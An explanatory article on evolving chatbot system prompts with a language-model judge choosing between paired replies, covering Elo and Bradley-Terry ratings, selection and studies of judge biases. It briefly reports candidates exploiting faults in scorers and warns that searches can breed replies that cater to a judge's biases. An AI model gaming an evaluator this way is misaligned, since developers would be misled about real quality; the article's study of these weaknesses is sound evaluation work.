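# Evolving Chatbots with a Language Model as the Pairwise Judge

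## How contests between chatbots become a fitness score

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, measures how good each one is, keeps the better ones, and alters or combines them to make new candidates. It repeats this cycle for as many rounds, called generations, as the budget allows. A candidate's fitness is the score or rank that determines whether it survives. For most of the method's history, engineers used it on problems where a computer could calculate fitness directly, such as from the length of a delivery route or the running time of a program.

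Chatbots fit that scheme badly. A builder may want a chatbot to be tactful, or to ask a question back at the right moment, and no formula computes either quality from a transcript. But the builder can describe the quality in words, and a language model (the kind of neural network that runs the chatbots themselves) can read the description and pick the better of two chatbots' replies to the same message. A model in this role is called a judge, the description is its criteria, and its choice is a pairwise verdict. A search that keeps the winners, varies them and has them compete again uses the judge's verdicts as its fitness measure.

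Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, describe the appeal of a language-model judge as a move from "computable metrics" to "describable qualities". The oracle in the title is the programmed check that earlier systems needed, such as a test of whether an algorithm is correct. They also warn that a judge's opinions are noisy and biased, so the search may produce candidates that cater to those biases without being any better.

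### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that admits uncertainty without becoming unhelpful. She writes four system prompts, which are standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. The four candidates, A, B, C and D, run on the same underlying model and differ only in their prompts. She also collects test messages like those real users send and writes the criteria for the judge.

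A program pairs up the candidates and gives both chatbots in a pair the same test message. If the messages differed, a poor chatbot could win because it got an easier question. The judge reads the message and both replies, then returns its verdict. After a number of matches, the program converts each candidate's wins and losses into a fitness score and drops the weaker candidates. A language model then rewrites the survivors' prompts, or merges two of them, to create new candidates that replace the dropped ones. The next generation goes through the same matches.

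*Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar loop, except that model instances debate the two replies before the verdict. It pairs candidates at random and gives both the same input. A population of four candidates is small but not unreasonable. Zhao and colleagues ran populations of four for three rounds, though their judge scored each candidate separately.

### What a candidate passes on

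*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) borrows biology's distinction between the genotype, which is the code that produces an individual, and the phenotype, which is the individual that results. Selection acts on the phenotype, while variation changes the genotype. For a chatbot, the genotype is whatever the child inherits, and the phenotype is its behaviour in conversation.

The simplest thing to inherit is the system prompt. It is ordinary text that a language model can rewrite, and changing it requires no access to the model's internals. A second option is a program wrapped around the model, such as one that makes it write three drafts and choose one. *EvoX* (2026), which states the search problem in general form, gives "programs or prompts" as examples of candidates. A builder could also evolve adapter weights, a comparatively small set of extra numbers that adjusts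 a large model whose own weights stay fixed. Random noise or averaging can produce a child adapter, but nobody can read the result to see what changed, and the builder must be able to load new weights into the model. Most published systems evolve prompts, code or single answers, and few evolve adapters.

Judging a single answer differs from judging a chatbot because the judge sees the whole answer. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a solution from the artifact that a judge can inspect, and a rendering step turns one into the other. When the task is to draw a chart, rendering means running the code. When the task is to write a text, the solution and the artifact are the same thing. A chatbot can produce any number of conversations, and no artifact shows them all, so the judge has to infer how good the chatbot is from the few it reads.

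Winning on a few test messages is weak evidence that one chatbot is better than another. Suppose A would beat B on 60 percent of all the messages users might send, and the judge never makes a mistake. A single test message would still pick the wrong winner 40 percent of the time. A majority over five messages would be wrong in about 32 percent of cases, and a majority over 25 in about 15 percent. Reducing the error rate to 2 percent would take around a hundred messages. These errors come from sampling alone, so the judge's reliability is a separate concern.

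### One verdict, followed through

A judging prompt for the developer's criterion might read as follows.

> Below are a user's message and two replies to it, Reply 1 and Reply 2. Decide which reply is better on one criterion only: it admits uncertainty without becoming unhelpful. A good reply says plainly what it cannot know from the message and still gives the user something to act on. A reply does badly if it presents a guess as a fact, or if it only lists doubts or sends the user elsewhere. Ignore length and formatting. Give your reasons in two or three sentences, then end with a line containing only the digit 1 or 2.

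In the test message, a user says their houseplant has yellow lower leaves and asks what is wrong with it. Candidate B, whose instruction is "Answer directly and with confidence", replies that the plant has had too much water and should get none for two weeks. Candidate A, whose instruction is "Give your best guess first, then say what would change it", replies that too much water is the most likely cause but that yellow leaves alone are not enough to be sure. It suggests pushing a finger into the soil and letting it dry out if it is wet, and adds that the plant may need water if the soil is dry.

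The program pastes the message and both replies into the prompt, with B's as Reply 1 and A's as Reply 2. The judge writes that Reply 1 treats one cause as certain although the message fits several, while Reply 2 says the cause is uncertain and offers a test the user can run immediately. The judge's last line is the digit 2, which the program matches to A and records as a win. A well-designed program would then repeat the match with the replies swapped, since judges show position bias, a tendency to prefer the reply in a particular position. If the two verdicts disagree, it can record a draw.

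The criterion has two halves, and this match tested only one. If B had replied that many things turn leaves yellow and that the user should ask a garden centre, A should still have won, this time for being useful. The prompt doesn't specify whether the overconfident reply should beat the evasive one. Each fails one half of the criterion, so the judge has to decide which failure is worse. Splitting the criteria into separate yes-or-no requirements, as Zhao and colleagues do, is one way to avoid leaving that decision to the judge.

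Nobody in this contest examined the plant. The judge chose the winner for how it talked about uncertainty, and would have given the same verdict even if B's diagnosis had been correct. The developer would need evidence from outside the evolutionary loop to find out whether the winning chatbot helps people keep plants alive.

### From verdicts to ratings

A pile of verdicts does not yet rank anyone, because candidates meet different opponents. Two methods of turning the pile into numbers are standard.

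The Elo rating comes from chess. Every candidate carries a running score, and before a match the two scores imply an expected result. For candidates i and j with ratings r_i and r_j, the expected score of i is

E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i) / 400))

This lies between 0 and 1, and without draws it is simply the predicted chance that i wins. After the match the rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

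new r_i = r_i + K × (S_i − E_i)

S_i is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and, if the program allows draws, one half for a draw. K sets how far a single verdict can move a rating. Nair and colleagues use these formulas and start every prompt at a rating of 1000.

In the houseplant match, with K = 32, A and B both start at 1000, so each has an expected score of 0.5. A wins and gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points, which B loses, leaving them at 1016 and 984. A next meets C, which is still at 1000. A's expected score is now 1 / (1 + 10^(−16/400)), or about 0.523. If A wins again, it gains 32 × 0.477, or about 15.3 points, and rises to 1031.3 while C falls to 984.7. If A loses, it drops 16.7 points. The difference between the possible gain and loss grows with the rating gap. A candidate at 1200 playing one at 1000 gains under 8 points if it wins and drops more than 24 if it loses.

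In the table, B and C have identical records, with one loss each to A, but their ratings differ by 0.7 because C played A second. Elo updates ratings after each verdict, so the order of the verdicts affects the result. This is tolerable in chess, where players improve and decline and recent games should count for more. A system prompt stays the same across all its matches, so there is no similar reason to give the later ones more weight.

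The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, takes all the verdicts together. It gives each candidate a hidden strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. If A beats B in three matches out of four, the best-fitting difference in their strengths is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which makes P equal 0.75. If B also beats C in three matches out of four, the difference between A and C is twice as large, and the model predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten, even though the two have never been compared. Only differences in strength affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary.

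Bradley-Terry uses the same curve as Elo on a different scale, with 400 Elo points equal to about 2.3 units of strength. The two methods calculate their numbers differently. If A has won every match, the Bradley-Terry strength that makes the verdicts most probable is infinite. A Bayesian fit avoids this by starting from a prior belief that strengths are moderate. Both methods assume that a single number per candidate is enough, so they can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

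### Who survives, and what the children look like

The simplest selection rule keeps the highest-rated candidates. In the example, D still has a rating of 1000 because it has played no matches. If the program keeps the best two of four, A survives on its results, and D survives only because it has no defeats. It would be better to give every candidate the same number of matches before selecting.

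Many systems choose parents at random, with probability weighted by fitness. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives each prompt a chance equal to its score divided by the sum of all scores. That works for test accuracy, where a prompt scoring 90 percent is twice as likely to be chosen as one scoring 45. With Elo, it nearly eliminates selection pressure, the strength with which differences in fitness affect survival. The ranking is as clear as before, but A, at 1031.3, would get 25.8 percent of the draws and B, at 984, would get 24.6 percent, because the difference between their ratings is small compared with the shared starting value of 1000.

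One remedy is to use weights based on the exponential of fitness, as *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) does. Dividing each rating by 20 before taking the exponential raises A's share to about 71 percent and gives D 15 percent and B and C about 7 percent each. A larger divisor makes the draw more even. Another approach is to exclude the weakest candidates first. The search loop in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) takes parents only from the best fifth of the population and weights those by fitness.

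A direct tournament needs no ratings. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) draws two individuals from the population and overwrites the less fit one with a mutated copy of the other. It compares their scores on sets of questions with known answers, but a judge's pairwise verdict could replace that comparison directly. This method takes little computation, but it keeps no record of past contests. If prompt A beats prompt B 60 percent of the time and a single message decides each contest, the better prompt is overwritten in four contests out of ten. With ratings, a good candidate can lose a contest and stay in the population.

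The next step is to make new prompts from the survivors. Sims changed his genotypes by adding random amounts to their numbers. Random changes to the letters of a prompt would mostly produce gibberish, so a language model does the rewriting. Fernando and colleagues add an instruction such as "Make a variant of the prompt" to the parent prompt and use the model's output as the child. They evolve those instructions too. Guo and colleagues have the model combine two parents and then alter the result. In another version, the model finds the parts where two prompts differ and changes only those, on the theory that whatever good prompts share is probably helping them.

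If D's prompt says "Ask one question back when the message leaves out something important", a cross with A might read: "Give your best guess first. If one missing fact would change it, ask for that fact." The judge's reasons can also guide this step. Zhao and colleagues pass the judge's criticisms of a parent to the model that writes the child, so that the model can target a known fault.

A child prompt has no contest results yet, so Nair and colleagues give it the same starting score as every other prompt, 1000. They also reserve places for new prompts, because older ones whose scores have already risen would otherwise crowd them out.

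Lee and colleagues found that evolution did much better than generating many candidates independently and keeping the best on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of planning trips with budgets and other constraints. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, succeeded on 5.6 percent of the tasks with one attempt. Taking the best of up to 800 independent attempts raised its success rate to 55.6 percent, and evolution with the same limit raised it to 95.6 percent. However, they evolved individual travel plans rather than chatbots, and a program checked every constraint instead of a language model judging pairs.

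Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, object to comparing methods by number of attempts, because an evolved attempt uses more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The model has to read the parents before it writes. They reanalyzed 600 logged runs on five tasks with three methods and found that a comparison at equal numbers of attempts gives evolution roughly six times as many tokens as independent sampling. When they equalized the tokens and removed the cases in which candidates had exploited faults in the scorer, evolution's lead shrank to 5 percent or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. On the other three, all from one task, its lead was still 23 to 28 percent.

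Those were programs with computed scores, so the result does not carry over directly to chatbots and judges. But a judged system should be compared with a similar baseline, in which the developer spends the same number of tokens, including the judge's, on a few hundred unrelated system prompts and lets the same judge choose among them.

### Where the method comes from

People did the judging first. In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that drew branching, insect-like figures and let the user pick which would have offspring. Sims extended the idea to textures and animated images. In each generation, the viewer chose one or two parents from a population of 20 to 40. Sims relied on viewers because he saw no good way to measure a picture's success automatically.

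*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002), a survey of about 250 papers, shows that the approach had spread by then to music, industrial design and the fitting of hearing aids. Takagi defines it as evolutionary computation with a human in place of the fitness function. A human judge makes sense for hearing aids, since only the wearer knows how the world sounds through one. But people got tired of looking and listening, so searches usually had to stop after 10 or 20 generations.

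Prompt evolution, by contrast, used fitness that a computer could calculate. The two early systems both date from 2023. Guo and colleagues scored each prompt on a development set (examples with known answers) and reported the final prompt's results on separate test data. On seven language-understanding tasks with the small model Alpaca-7b, average accuracy rose from 71 percent with hand-written instructions to 77 percent with the better of their two algorithms. Fernando and colleagues scored each prompt on 100 question-and-answer pairs at a time. On a set of school mathematics problems, their search ended with a prompt that was essentially the single word "SOLUTION". Accuracy with this prompt was 83.9 percent, compared with 80.2 percent for a rival method's "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Few people would have written the winning prompt by hand, but the search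 selected prompts only by their scores, which here were based on correct answers.

Tact and candour have no known answers to score against. In the same year, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used a language model's opinion instead. The system evolved short texts, including opinion pieces about vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician. A judge answered yes or no to a question about each text's quality, and the relative probability of the two answers became the fitness. This score was pointwise, meaning that the judge graded each text on its own. A second question placed the text on a scale such as romance to horror. A new text had to beat only the text currently holding the same place on that scale, which kept the collection varied. Human raters then assessed a selection of the results and agreed reasonably well with the judge. That check matters more than the system's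 own scores, because those came from the same judge that had selected the texts.

The pairwise form also comes from chatbot training. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) traces it from reinforcement learning on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. Later methods, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, let a language model make the comparisons, with results of similar quality. Studies of ready-made models as judges then found that they often agree with people about which of two answers is better, so a search can use one directly without training a preference model. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* does this when the loop accepts or rejects a new candidate. The high average agreement is encouraging, but the studies measured it on answers to many kinds of task, while the loop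 needs a judge that can distinguish between the close relatives of its best candidates that fill the population when a search is working.

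## Systematic biases in a judge's choice between two answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic comparison of language-model judges with people. The researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, coding and math, and collected answers from six chatbots. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. The researchers also took 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply.

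On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 and a person chose the same winner in 85 percent of the cases where both chose one, compared with 81 percent for two people. These figures leave out ties and pairs on which GPT-4's choice changed when the answers swapped places. This exclusion leaves only 859 of 1,343 votes. When the excluded votes are counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 percent of the time and people agreed with each other 63 percent of the time. Guessing would give 33 percent.

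Agreement also depended on how unequal the two chatbots were, ranging from about 70 percent for the closest pairs to nearly 100 percent for the most unequal. For close relatives in an evolving population, it is probably near 70 percent. If the remaining errors were random, more verdicts would average them out. But a biased judge favours the same kind of reply every time, so averaging does not remove the bias, and repeated selection can amplify it.

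Zheng and colleagues tested for three such biases: an answer's position, its length and its author. They also found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to math questions in 14 of 20 trials, including on some questions it could solve itself. When GPT-4 first wrote its own solution and then judged the answers with that solution beside them, it failed in 3 of 20 trials. Zheng and colleagues and the later researchers discussed here all had judges compare fixed sets of answers, and none of them evolved anything.

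### Position bias

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed each pair of answers to a judge in both orders. The test was hard because the answers were so similar that even people could not always tell them apart. GPT-4 chose the same answer both times in 65 percent of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 46 percent and Claude-v1 in 24 percent. When a judge's choice changed with the order, it usually favoured the answer shown first. Claude-v1 also favoured the name "Assistant A". When the researchers changed the names in the prompt, the share of pairs in which it favoured the first answer fell from 75 to 11 percent.

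More recent work adds position to the Bradley-Terry model as an extra term. If candidate i's reply comes first, the judge picks it over j's with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j + κ)))

κ is positive when the judge favors the answer shown first and negative when it favors the one shown second. When κ = 1, the first of two equally good answers wins 73 percent of the time.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated position bias, κ, for fifteen judges, ranging from small open models to Claude Opus 4.8. The lowest value was −2.40, for DeepSeek-chat, which implies that the first of two equal answers wins only 8 percent of the time. Some more capable judges favored the first answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 had values of 1.42, 1.36 and 0.95, so the first of two equal answers would win 81, 80 and 72 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V4-pro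 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no position bias. Neither a judge's price nor its general ability predicts the direction or size of the effect, so developers have to measure it for their own judge and prompt.

### Verbosity bias

The 2023 test of verbosity bias used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the researchers put the reworded copy before the original list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91 percent of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 9 percent.

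Such crude padding may no longer work. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, marked answers down for obvious filler. But when two answers had the same content, it always chose the one with added authoritative-sounding clauses. It also chose the formatted answer in every pair that differed only in formatting. The judge favors answers that look substantial, and only part of that bias can be measured by word count alone.

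For their main experiment, they assembled answers of known quality from true and false statements. Each pool held 30 answers to a factual question, exactly five of which were entirely true. An answer's quality was its number of true statements minus its number of false ones. They added empty elaborations to about half of the answers, chosen without regard to quality. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, giving 870 verdicts per pool.

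In the table, c is how much elaboration adds to an answer's apparent strength, on the same scale as s and κ. Recall is the share of the five fully correct answers that the judge ranked in its top five. The corrected ranking comes from a model that includes c, and the uncorrected ranking comes from a model that omits both c and κ.

| Judge | Pools | c (elaboration) | κ (position) | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
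|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | +0.35 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | +1.08 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | +1.32 | −1.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | −2.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | +1.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
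| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | +1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | +0.32 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 1 | +0.22 | −0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | +1.74 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

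The first five judges can tell good answers from bad ones, but elaboration distorts their rankings. If a search kept the top five of 30 answers on Llama's uncorrected ranking, on average half of those kept would contain a false statement. More comparisons would not help, because the ranking converges to the wrong order. The correction raised recall for all five judges, though only Llama and Qwen had enough pools for the gain to be statistically significant.

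Xu and colleagues describe the bias as strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier judges, the most capable models. The evidence that it is absent in frontier judges is thin. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini-2.5-pro each judged only one pool, and no judge with perfect recall judged more than three. Perfect recall also shows only that the bias was too weak to overturn the quality differences in these pools. If Sonnet's coefficient of 0.46 is taken at face value, Sonnet would still choose the elaborated one of two equally good answers 61 percent of the time, which could decide a contest between a parent and a child.

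The finding about cheap judges matters more for evolution, because an evolutionary search requires many comparisons. The frontier judges in the study cost 10 to 100 times as much per comparison as the cheap ones.

### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that judges gave their own answers with those that people gave them. GPT-4 gave itself a 10 percent higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25 percent higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers declined to call this self-preference, because the data were limited and the judges also favoured some other models. A controlled test would need the same answer in two models' styles, but rewriting an answer in another style tends to change its quality too.

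*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, as both candidates and judges. The models answered 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from difficult Chatbot Arena questions, and each judge's verdicts were used to calculate a separate set of Elo ratings. The paper measures self-preference as the percentage by which a model's rating of itself exceeds the average rating it gets from the other nine. The reported values range from −38 percent for GPT-4o, which rated itself lower than the others did, to +90 percent for GLM-4-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

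The Arena-Hard ratings printed in the paper do not reproduce that range. They give about −1 percent for GPT-4o and +57 percent for GLM-4-Flash, with the other eight models in between. On a second dataset of 100 prompts, the paper's figures of −21 and +56 percent match its printed ratings. The percentages also depend on the average rating, which is arbitrary (1200 here), so the gap in points is easier to interpret. On the second dataset, GLM-4-Flash rated itself about 400 points above the average rating the other judges gave it, and GPT-4o rated itself about 220 points below the average it received.

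The second dataset also has ratings based on human preferences. In both extreme cases these are close to the average from the other nine judges and far from the model's rating of itself, which suggests that the gap is not due to errors by the other judges. GLM-4-Flash was rated 718 by people, 714 on average by the other models and 1118 by itself. GPT-4o's ratings, in the same order, were 1050, 1039 and 821.

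In the developer's search from the previous section, every candidate runs on the same model. If that model is also the judge, it wrote both replies in each match, so a general preference for its own writing should largely cancel out. The judge could still favour a prompt that brings out the model's most typical style. The bias is more serious when candidates run on different models, since one of them may run on the same model as the judge.

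### Language bias

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether judges favour answers in particular languages. They took multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages besides English, and kept 11,478 per language. A judge saw the question, the correct answer and one wrong answer, and was instructed to pick the better answer and ignore language.

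In the mixed-language test, one answer was in English and the other was in another language. Zhou and colleagues calculated the judge's English preference as its accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. A judge that scored 90 percent in the first case and 70 percent in the second would have an English preference of 20 points. Without a bias, the difference should be close to zero.

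Most of the seven judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, the judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B, designed for multilingual use, still almost always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus-14B, trained specifically as a multilingual judge, almost always favoured the non-English one. GPT-5.1 was also a judge, but to limit costs it was given the mixed-language pairs in only one order. Xu and colleagues measured position bias in that model, so its result is less reliable.

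Accuracy varied even when both answers were in the same language. Judges did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where some scored close to chance. The gap was smaller for math and engineering than for subjects such as psychology and business. Zhou and colleagues tested whether judges favour text that is more predictable to them, which could explain the differences because English is more predictable to these models. They found only a modest correlation between an answer's predictability and the judge's choices. Language still made a difference after they accounted for predictability, most of all for languages with little training data.

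If a chatbot has users in several countries, a candidate that tends to drift into English could win matches for that reason alone. Searching in only one language avoids this, but the fitness scores would be much noisier if that language were Yoruba or Swahili.

### Why verdicts cannot separate quality from taste

To generalize the correction in the table, a developer could record each reply's length, language or author, add a term for that trait to the Bradley-Terry model, and estimate from the verdicts how much the judge favors it. Xu and colleagues prove that this cannot work when every candidate has its own unknown quality and its trait stays the same in every match.

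Suppose candidate P gives better replies and candidate L merely gives longer ones. Let c be the judge's bias toward longer replies. Ignoring position bias, the log-odds of P winning (the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) are P's quality, minus L's quality, minus c. If P has a quality of 1, L has 0 and c is 1.5, the log-odds are −0.5 and P wins only 38 percent of its matches. The developer has to infer the cause from that percentage, and several explanations fit it equally well.

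| Possible explanation | Quality of P | Quality of L | c | Log-odds that P wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge likes length (the truth) | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| The judge is indifferent to length | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 − 1.5 − 0 = −0.5 |
| The judge dislikes length | 1 | 2.5 | −1 | 1 − 2.5 + 1 = −0.5 |

A million more matches would pin down the 38 percent and leave all three explanations standing. More candidates do not help either. Let x_i be 1 for a long-winded candidate and 0 for a brief one, and take any number δ. Add δ to the quality of every long-winded candidate and subtract δ from c. For any pair, the log-odds become

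(s_i + δx_i) − (s_j + δx_j) + (c − δ)(x_i − x_j) = s_i − s_j + c(x_i − x_j)

The terms in δ cancel, so every predicted win rate stays the same. The verdicts determine only the apparent quality s_i + c·x_i. The same is true for any fixed trait of a candidate, such as always answering in English or running on the judge's own model.

Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 pools of real verdicts, separate from the fifteen-judge experiment. Four open judges each assessed pools of four sizes, from 16 answers to 80, with three random draws per size. The researchers refitted all the qualities for a range of values of c and measured how well the model explained the verdicts. In all 48 pools, the fit was identical for every value they tried, even though the largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. They note that statisticians in psychological testing have long known of this kind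 of impossibility, but object that people who "debias" judges report the result as if they had measured it.

The corrected model in the fifteen-judge table could still estimate c because of its prior, an assumption made before any verdicts are collected, which treats quality and elaboration as unrelated. For a yes-or-no trait, the estimate is roughly the average apparent quality of answers with the trait minus that of answers without it, shrunk toward zero. The model treats that whole difference as bias, which was correct in the artificial pools because the researchers had assigned elaboration independently of quality.

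When longer answers are better, the correction also removes genuine differences in quality. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, it lowered recall of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and the trait being corrected for passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. An evolving population could easily cross that threshold. For example, if the criteria reward admitting uncertainty while still giving the user something to act on, the better replies may well need more words.

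### Swapping the order

Position avoids this problem because it is a property of the match and the developer can change it. Suppose κ = 1 in the contest between P and L. When P's reply comes first, its log-odds rise from −0.5 to 0.5 and it wins 62 percent of the time. When L's reply comes first, P's log-odds fall to −1.5 and it wins 18 percent of the time. Half the difference between the two log-odds is κ, and their midpoint, −0.5, is P's log-odds without the position effect. But L's reply is longer in both orders, so the −0.5 still combines quality with the judge's preference for length. For the five most biased judges in the table, swapping the order and taking a majority vote gave an average recall of 0.61, the same as with no correction.

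Zheng and colleagues judged every match in both orders and recorded a draw when the verdicts disagreed. This doubles the number of calls and loses information, because many biased verdicts become draws that don't show which answer is better. GPT-4 would have produced draws on 35 percent of their pairs of similar answers. An alternative that uses fewer calls per match is to randomize the order and rely on a large number of matches.

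*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that averaging the two orders does not remove position bias exactly. P's average win rate is 40 percent, compared with the 38 percent it would get from a judge with no position bias. Fitting κ avoids this discrepancy, and *DIAL* shows that this does not always require both orders of every pair, though it does require some variety in the order. If a program always shows the parent first and the child second, an advantage for the first place cannot be distinguished from an advantage for parents.

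### Panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes using a panel of different models instead of one large judge, because their different biases should partly cancel out. It tests judges by how well their scores match human votes from Chatbot Arena.

The *UDA* data support this up to a point. On the 100 prompts with human ratings, individual judges' ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 with people's. Averaging all ten judges' ratings raised the correlation to 0.89, although these figures are rough because only ten models were rated. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small neural network to adjust each judge's Elo updates toward the panel's consensus, using the judge's own answer to the prompt as a clue to its preferences. That raised the judges' average correlation with people to 0.81, still below the 0.89 from plain averaging. Without the judge's own answer as an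 input, the judges agreed with each other even more closely, but the correlation with people fell to 0.51.

Agreement within a panel is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, and averaging does not remove a bias that most members share. In the printed ratings, people put Claude 3.5 last of the ten models, at 664, but all ten judges rated it at least 230 points higher, and their average placed it above three other models. A panel of cheap judges would have a similar problem with elaboration, since the five most biased judges that Xu and colleagues tested come from five different model families and are all biased in the same direction. A panel also multiplies the cost of each verdict by its number of members.

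### Designed comparisons and human labels

Ordinary matches do not contain the information needed to separate quality from taste. To get it, Xu and colleagues write the same content in a brief and an elaborated version and have the judge compare the two. The versions are equal in quality by construction, so any preference that remains after swapping their order must come from taste. If a judge with no position bias picks the elaborated version four times out of five, c is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. In their experiments, these comparisons made c measurable in every pool, and larger pools gave more evidence. For a chatbot, someone has to write two versions of a reply that differ in one trait but not in quality, and the result covers only that trait.

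They also propose using trusted labels to decide whether to apply the length correction. The developer obtains a small number of verdicts from people or a strong judge, and turns on the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more labels, the check never switched on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials per label budget, though with 60 pools the true rate could be as high as 6 percent. The check was also overcautious, switching on a useful correction only 34 percent of the time with ten labels and 59 percent with 40.

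*DIAL* uses human labels to adjust the ranking itself. It first estimates each judge's ratings with position bias removed. It then breaks all the judges' ratings into a shared ranking and a few patterns of disagreement. One pattern might separate judges that favor long replies from those that favor short ones. The method assumes that human preferences are a weighted mixture of these patterns and estimates the weights from human comparisons. Cai and colleagues tested it in simulations and on three sets of human preferences, with over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. They report rankings close to people's from limited human labels.

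This method needs fewer human votes because it estimates fewer numbers. Rating 30 candidates from human votes alone means estimating 29 differences in strength. With one shared ranking and two patterns of disagreement, the human votes only have to determine three weights. If the judges' patterns are known exactly, the theory in *DIAL* puts the expected error from limited human data at 29/(2n) in the first case and 3/(2n) in the second, where n is the number of human comparisons.

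That advantage depends on people's preferences lying within the judges' patterns. If people value something that no judge responds to, no choice of weights can represent it, and an error Δ remains however many labels the developer collects. In the example, the advantage disappears once n times Δ exceeds 13. *DIAL* therefore includes an adjustable weight that shifts the estimate toward the human votes when the two sources conflict. A developer evolving chatbots would also need fresh human votes from time to time to check that weights fitted to one generation still describe what people prefer among its descendants.

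## Near-ties, contradictory verdicts and the ranking they produce

A judge can contradict itself in three ways. It may give a different verdict when the same comparison is repeated. It may change its choice when the two replies swap places. Or its verdicts may each be stable but together form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Developers need to know which failure they have because the remedies differ. All three are most common in near-ties, which are matches between candidates of almost equal quality.

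### Asking the same question again

Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, although small rounding differences on the provider's computers can still change the output.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two cheap OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. The pairs were close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A pair's flip rate is the share of its 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. The average flip rate was 13.6 percent, but the median was 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, and eight of the 29 pairs exceeded 20 percent for each judge. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

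These flip rates mix randomness with position bias, because the program also shuffled the order of the answers between trials. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate near 50 percent without being random.

A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts in 86.6 percent of cases, and a majority of 11 matched it in about 95 percent. For the 15 least stable questions, even a majority of 15 matched it only 90 percent of the time. All 50 verdicts come from the same judge, so a verdict that matches their majority can still be wrong.

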